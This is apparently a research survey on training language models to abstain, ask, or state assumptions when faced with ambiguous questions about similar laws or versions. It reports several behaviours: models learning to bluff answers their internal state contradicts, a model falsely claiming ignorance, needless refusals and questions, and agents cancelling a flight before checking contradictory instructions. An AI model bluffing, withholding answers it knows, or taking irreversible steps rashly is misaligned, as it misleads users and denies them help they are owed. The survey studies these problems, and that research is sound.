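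After models had learned to bluff in the logic task, a simple classifier could still predict the right verdict from their internal state with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The internal state still encoded the distinction, though the models' answers no longer reflected it.

Something similar could happen when a model judges whether two articles describe the same version of a law. A checker can confirm a difference, such as two signing dates, but finding none does not prove that the versions are the same. A reward that accepts "same version" whenever the checker finds nothing could teach a model to merge near-duplicates. (This is an inference, since the study did not involve documents.)

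Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a model for abstaining on school mathematics problems. It was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so it was predicted to switch from answering to abstaining once the penalty for a wrong answer passed 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In practice, it kept answering at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it falsely said "I don't know".

### Creating the missing doubt

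Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already gives sometimes. On open-ended mathematics, the Granite model that Jha and colleagues trained answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of questions before training and to none afterwards, even though abstaining received a higher reward than a wrong answer.

The same problem arises when a conflation is consistent. If the model attributes the safety reports to Order 14179 in all eight answers, every reward is −1 and every advantage is 0. The model therefore learns nothing from that question under the three-way reward, although it may learn caution from other questions.

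*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied knowledge overshadowing) penalises wrong answers more heavily when the model is more confident. It measures confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. A wrong answer loses 1 point plus half the square of this confidence, which comes to 1.45 points at 95% confidence and 1.15 at 55%. The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the question. It is about 0.49 if the model also gave six wrong answers and no right ones, and about −0.49 if it gave six right answers and no wrong ones.

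These rewards can differ even when all eight answers are wrong, as long as the model's confidence in them varies. In principle, training could then make the conflated answer less likely, though it would favour a less confident wrong answer before it favoured an abstention.

Compared with the three-way reward, CalibraRL lowered Llama 3 8B's wrong answers from 20.3% to 14.2% in the published scores across three question sets, but it also lowered right answers from 42.2% to 36.0%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong answers fell from 22.9% to 19.2% and right answers rose from 38.3% to 40.0%. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, also improved. The average gap between the two was 30.8% smaller than in the untrained models, but it was still 13 to 35 percentage points.

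As a baseline, Wei and colleagues tested another approach, which does not depend on the model's uncertainty. They asked the model each training question 256 times and, if no answer was right, made "I don't know" the target for fine-tuning. This would catch a conflation that the model repeats every time, but it was less effective overall than the three-way reward. With search results in the prompt, Llama still gave wrong answers to 48.8% of questions.

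Near-duplicate pairs could supply such targets on purpose. A developer might train a model on three versions of one question:

| Question | Target |
|---|---|
| What was the maximum first penalty in the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025? | $10 million |
| What is it in the Act as signed in December 2025? | $1 million |
| What is it in the RAISE Act? | Both figures with their versions, or a question about which version the user means |

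If a model reports 95% confidence on many such questions but is right on only half, Che and colleagues' reward would push its reported confidence towards 50%. Its confidence may then be equally low for right and wrong answers. To separate them, the model needs some internal sign of which facts it has mixed up, and that sign may be weak. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions it had answered wrongly, it learned to do so far less well for familiar subjects than for unfamiliar ones.

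Some indirect evidence favours using pairs. Itai and colleagues computed their abstention directions both from matched pairs of questions that differed in one element and from unrelated sets of questions. Steering with the directions from matched pairs changed the model's behaviour more, presumably because the pairs isolated what makes a question unanswerable. However, they steered a model that was already trained, and fine-tuning on pairs might work differently.

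*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports training them to answer "I don't know" when a question about a policy, status or regulatory record gives no clear date or version. This would cover "What is the maximum penalty under the RAISE Act?", but it teaches the model to withhold an answer when it could give the figures for both versions.

### Does abstention carry over to ambiguous names?

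None of these studies trained a model to abstain and then tested it on people, laws or releases with similar names. Arora and colleagues came closest by testing their mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions that includes two sets of ambiguous ones. The model's average F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as they prompted it to be more cautious. An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590.

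The improvement shows that the prompt still controlled the model's caution outside mathematics, but it does not show that the model recognised ambiguity. About 45% of the questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would score about 0.62 on the whole collection. The effect varied between question sets, and the model may have abstained on some questions because they were hard rather than ambiguous.

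Learning to abstain on one set of factual questions does not always transfer well to another. After training on trivia, CalibraRL gave more right answers than wrong ones on a set of real search questions, by 9.7 percentage points. On questions that combine facts from several documents, it gave more wrong answers than right ones, by 1.4 points.

Models may also need separate training to handle ambiguity. According to *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), the original AbstentionBench study found that models were especially poor at abstaining on underspecified questions, and that training for reasoning made abstention worse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to abstain and then ask for the missing information, but its first training stage leaves out data focused on vague questions and concentrates on clear questions that lack the information needed for an answer.

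### Training models to ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* found that models rarely ask which item a user means. They may ask about other things instead. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studied dialogues in which a user refers to one of several objects. Without training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions offered help, such as adding an item to the cart.

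Fine-tuning on examples helped the model ask the right number of questions, which it did in 89.1% of cases that needed two and 66.7% of those that needed three. Reinforcement learning was less stable. In one GRPO run, the model learned to answer after a single question in 84% of these cases.

It is harder to reward useful questions than to reward any question. Some methods let the model question a simulated user and reward the model if its final answer improves. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) combines a reward for how informative a question is with a bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous. With only the first reward, the model asked useful questions but too rarely, and with only the bonus it asked more questions but they were less useful.

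That method needs labels marking which requests are ambiguous. Without them, the paper suggests estimating ambiguity with a measure such as semantic entropy, but this would miss ambiguous questions that the model always answers the same way. The simulated users also cooperate and answer accurately, which real users may not do.

### Four ways to respond

The four main responses to an ambiguous question differ in what the model has to know and in what they cost the user.

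| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | "I can't say what the maximum penalty is." | Withholds facts the model may know |
| Ask | "Do you mean the bill passed in June or the version signed in December?" | Delays the answer |
| Answer for each candidate | "$10 million as passed in June, $1 million as signed in December." | Becomes long when there are many candidates |
| Name the item assumed | "As signed in December 2025, the Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation." | Answers the wrong question if the assumption is wrong |

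Abstaining is appropriate when the model cannot answer the question for any of the candidates. Otherwise it is usually the least helpful response. Answering for each candidate works well when there are only a few, such as two versions of a bill. Giving a separate answer for each reading counts as proper abstention under the rubric in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

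Whether to ask or to name an assumption depends on the cost of a question. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a question costs k, and a wrong assumption that the user notices costs d. If the model's assumption is right with probability q, and it knows the facts about every candidate, asking is better when

1 − k > q − (1 − q)d

or, rearranged, when k < (1 − q)(1 + d). With d = 0.2 and q = 0.6, asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.48 points. With q = 0.95, the limit is 0.06. A needless question is a small cost once but adds up over many conversations, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that a request that is ambiguous from one user can be perfectly clear from another. A lawyer who has been discussing compliance with the RAISE Act almost certainly means the signed version.

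Naming the item assumed is especially useful against conflation because a model can do it routinely, whether or not it is uncertain. If it assumes the wrong order, the user can see the mistake and correct it. If it names the right order but gives another order's contents, the user at least knows which official text to check. Training could reward this directly, since a program can test whether an answer about a law gives a version or date.

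Developers' published guidelines recommend a mixture of these responses. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a request is unclear, the model should generally state its assumptions and attempt an answer, unless a mistake would be too serious. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should express calibrated uncertainty and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

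Mistakes can do more harm when a model acts on the user's behalf. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was safe to carry out, and the other was changed slightly so that the model should refuse or ask. In one pair, the user wanted a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law, but the registry listed the approved version as 2025.

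A model must get both tasks in a pair right to score on this test, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. A model's skill at completing tasks was a weak predictor of its skill at holding back. Some models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and by then asking the user could no longer save the original seat.
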